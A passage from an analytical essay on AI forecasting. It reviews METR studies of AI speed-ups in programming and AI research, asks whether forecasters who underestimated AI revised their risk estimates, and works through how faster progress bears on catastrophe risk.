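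That caution was justified. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both intervals included zero. The true gains were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. METR therefore treats the figures as only very weak evidence of the size of the gains.

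Later evidence points further in the same direction. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use one of two AI models on a programming problem. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compares two models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

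METR also spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

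A reader who concluded in 2025 that AI would not speed up AI research should have reversed that view by now. The experts who had expected a 38% saving were still wrong, because they were predicting the effect of early-2025 tools on those particular programmers. They may have been right about the direction of progress but expected it too early.

### Did anyone change their estimate of risk?

None of these studies asked the people who had been wrong for a new estimate of AI risk. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Nobody appears to have published later estimates of extinction risk from the same group. Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey has only one set of answers about extremely bad outcomes, collected before the year's results were known. The emergent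 misalignment survey measured surprise, and the experts in METR's trial predicted only a change in working time.

Between 2025 and 2026, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the panel's experts did, as one would expect from a group that had underestimated AI more. This is only indirect evidence about risk estimates, because the scale counts benefits as well as harms.

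After the forecasters in the Active Site study learned that language models had helped novices less than predicted, 40% lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. No comparable study seems to have followed people who learned that AI was *more* capable than they had predicted. People may react differently to that error, since it could require them to admit that a danger they had dismissed was closer than they had thought.

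A little evidence suggests that people correct their views on the question they got wrong. Todd changed the way he extrapolated. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, and METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR tentatively explains this by its staff's knowledge of how far the programmers in its trial had overestimated AI's help. The staff may also have corrected too much, or have done work where AI was less useful. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether those who misjudged their future gains become more careful.

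The Forecasting Research Institute could run a similar test on risk with the tournament's superforecasters. It could remind a random half of them that they had given the olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, then ask all of them for the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100. Any difference between the halves would show the effect of being reminded of the failed forecast, separately from everything else that has happened since 2022.

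### Why faster progress need not mean greater risk

Even a superforecaster who reacted perfectly might still have a low estimate. Suppose that in 2022 they gave rapid AI progress a 10% chance and thought it would make catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress would. The newer panel's median estimates for 2100 have the same ratio. An overall estimate of 0.38% then implies a risk of about 0.27% if progress is slow and 1.36% if it is rapid. If events since 2022 completely convinced them that progress is rapid, they should raise their estimate to 1.36%. That is more than triple their original estimate, so it would be odd for them not to change it at all, but it is still less than half of the experts' 3%.

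Progress without the expected harm can also be reassuring. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views. On the first, AI able to win an olympiad gold medal would have a 20% chance of causing a major disaster within a year, and on the second, a 2% chance. If such AI arrives and a year passes without a disaster, their credence in the first view should fall from 50% to about 45%. If the AI arrived a decade earlier than they expected, they should also worry that more powerful systems are closer, but the mildly encouraging evidence about AI at this level partly offsets that worry.

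Benchmark scores can also rise much faster than AI's usefulness for real work or its ability to do damage. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities. A forecaster who underestimated the scores might therefore have been less wrong about the effects. Revenue is a counterexample. Companies evidently find AI useful enough to pay for, and even the AI Digest respondents expected only about half the actual revenue.

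The same caution applies when AI disappoints. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend heavily on how people and institutions adopt it. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-5 was a letdown, and some moved towards this position as a result. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told those readers that they might not have understood the position. If it does not depend on models being weak, neither a weak model nor the much stronger models of 2026 are good evidence about whether it is correct.
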